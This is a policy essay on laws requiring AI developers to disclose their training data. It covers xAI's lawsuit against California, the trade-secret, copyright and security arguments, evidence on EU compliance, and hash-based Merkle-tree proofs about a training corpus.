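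xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company later argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. It also calls the law vague, and says it violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. California replies that the law asks only for general descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. The state regards the summaries as "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), which courts protect less strongly.

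In March 2026, a district judge refused to suspend the law. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026) stresses that the judge decided only that xAI had not met the standard for emergency relief, not that the law is constitutional. At the appeal hearing on 18 November, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeals court had published no decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force. Lawfare expects the case to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

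The trade-secret objection is stronger against a detailed list of training data than against the summaries developers have published. According to Popular AI, OpenAI and xAI describe their data in broad categories, such as public internet data and user data. These categories give little information to a rival or to an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing.

Copyright is a more concrete worry for developers, since a named source can become evidence in a lawsuit. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. But the risk of lawsuits is a weak argument against disclosure, because one of the EU rule's stated aims is to help copyright holders enforce their rights. Security is a better reason for caution, since a list of the most heavily used domains could help an attacker choose which sites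 to poison, although public datasets already reveal many of those domains.

How much work disclosure takes depends mostly on how well the developer recorded its sources. A developer with a manifest can produce a list of domains automatically, while one that has collected data for years without recording its sources would have to reconstruct them. The EU lets small companies publish shorter lists, which reduces the work of publishing but not of reconstructing sources.

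Evidence on compliance is limited and mostly predates enforcement in the EU. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, had found five EU summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. The form had been available for almost six months, and several large providers had released updated models in that time. This early count doesn't establish how providers behave now that the AI Office can fine them. In California, CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply.

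The number of summaries is also weak evidence of their usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues propose 242 checks covering clarity, completeness, consistency, correctness, accessibility and ease of understanding. Correctness is the hardest for an outsider to judge, because the corpus stays private.

Hashes could let a developer prove some claims about its training corpus without publishing it. In a Merkle tree, a program hashes the documents, combines the hashes in pairs and repeats this until one hash remains. The developer publishes that last hash when it releases the model. If an author later asks about a book, the developer can prove that the exact text is in the tree. For six billion documents, the proof takes about 33 hashes, or one kilobyte. If the tree is sorted by hash, the developer can also prove that a text is absent by showing two adjacent hashes between which the text's hash would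 fall. However, changing a single character gives a text a different hash, so the search would miss a copy that isn't identical. The tree also doesn't prove that the developer trained only on the documents in it. An auditor with access to the training run would have to check that.
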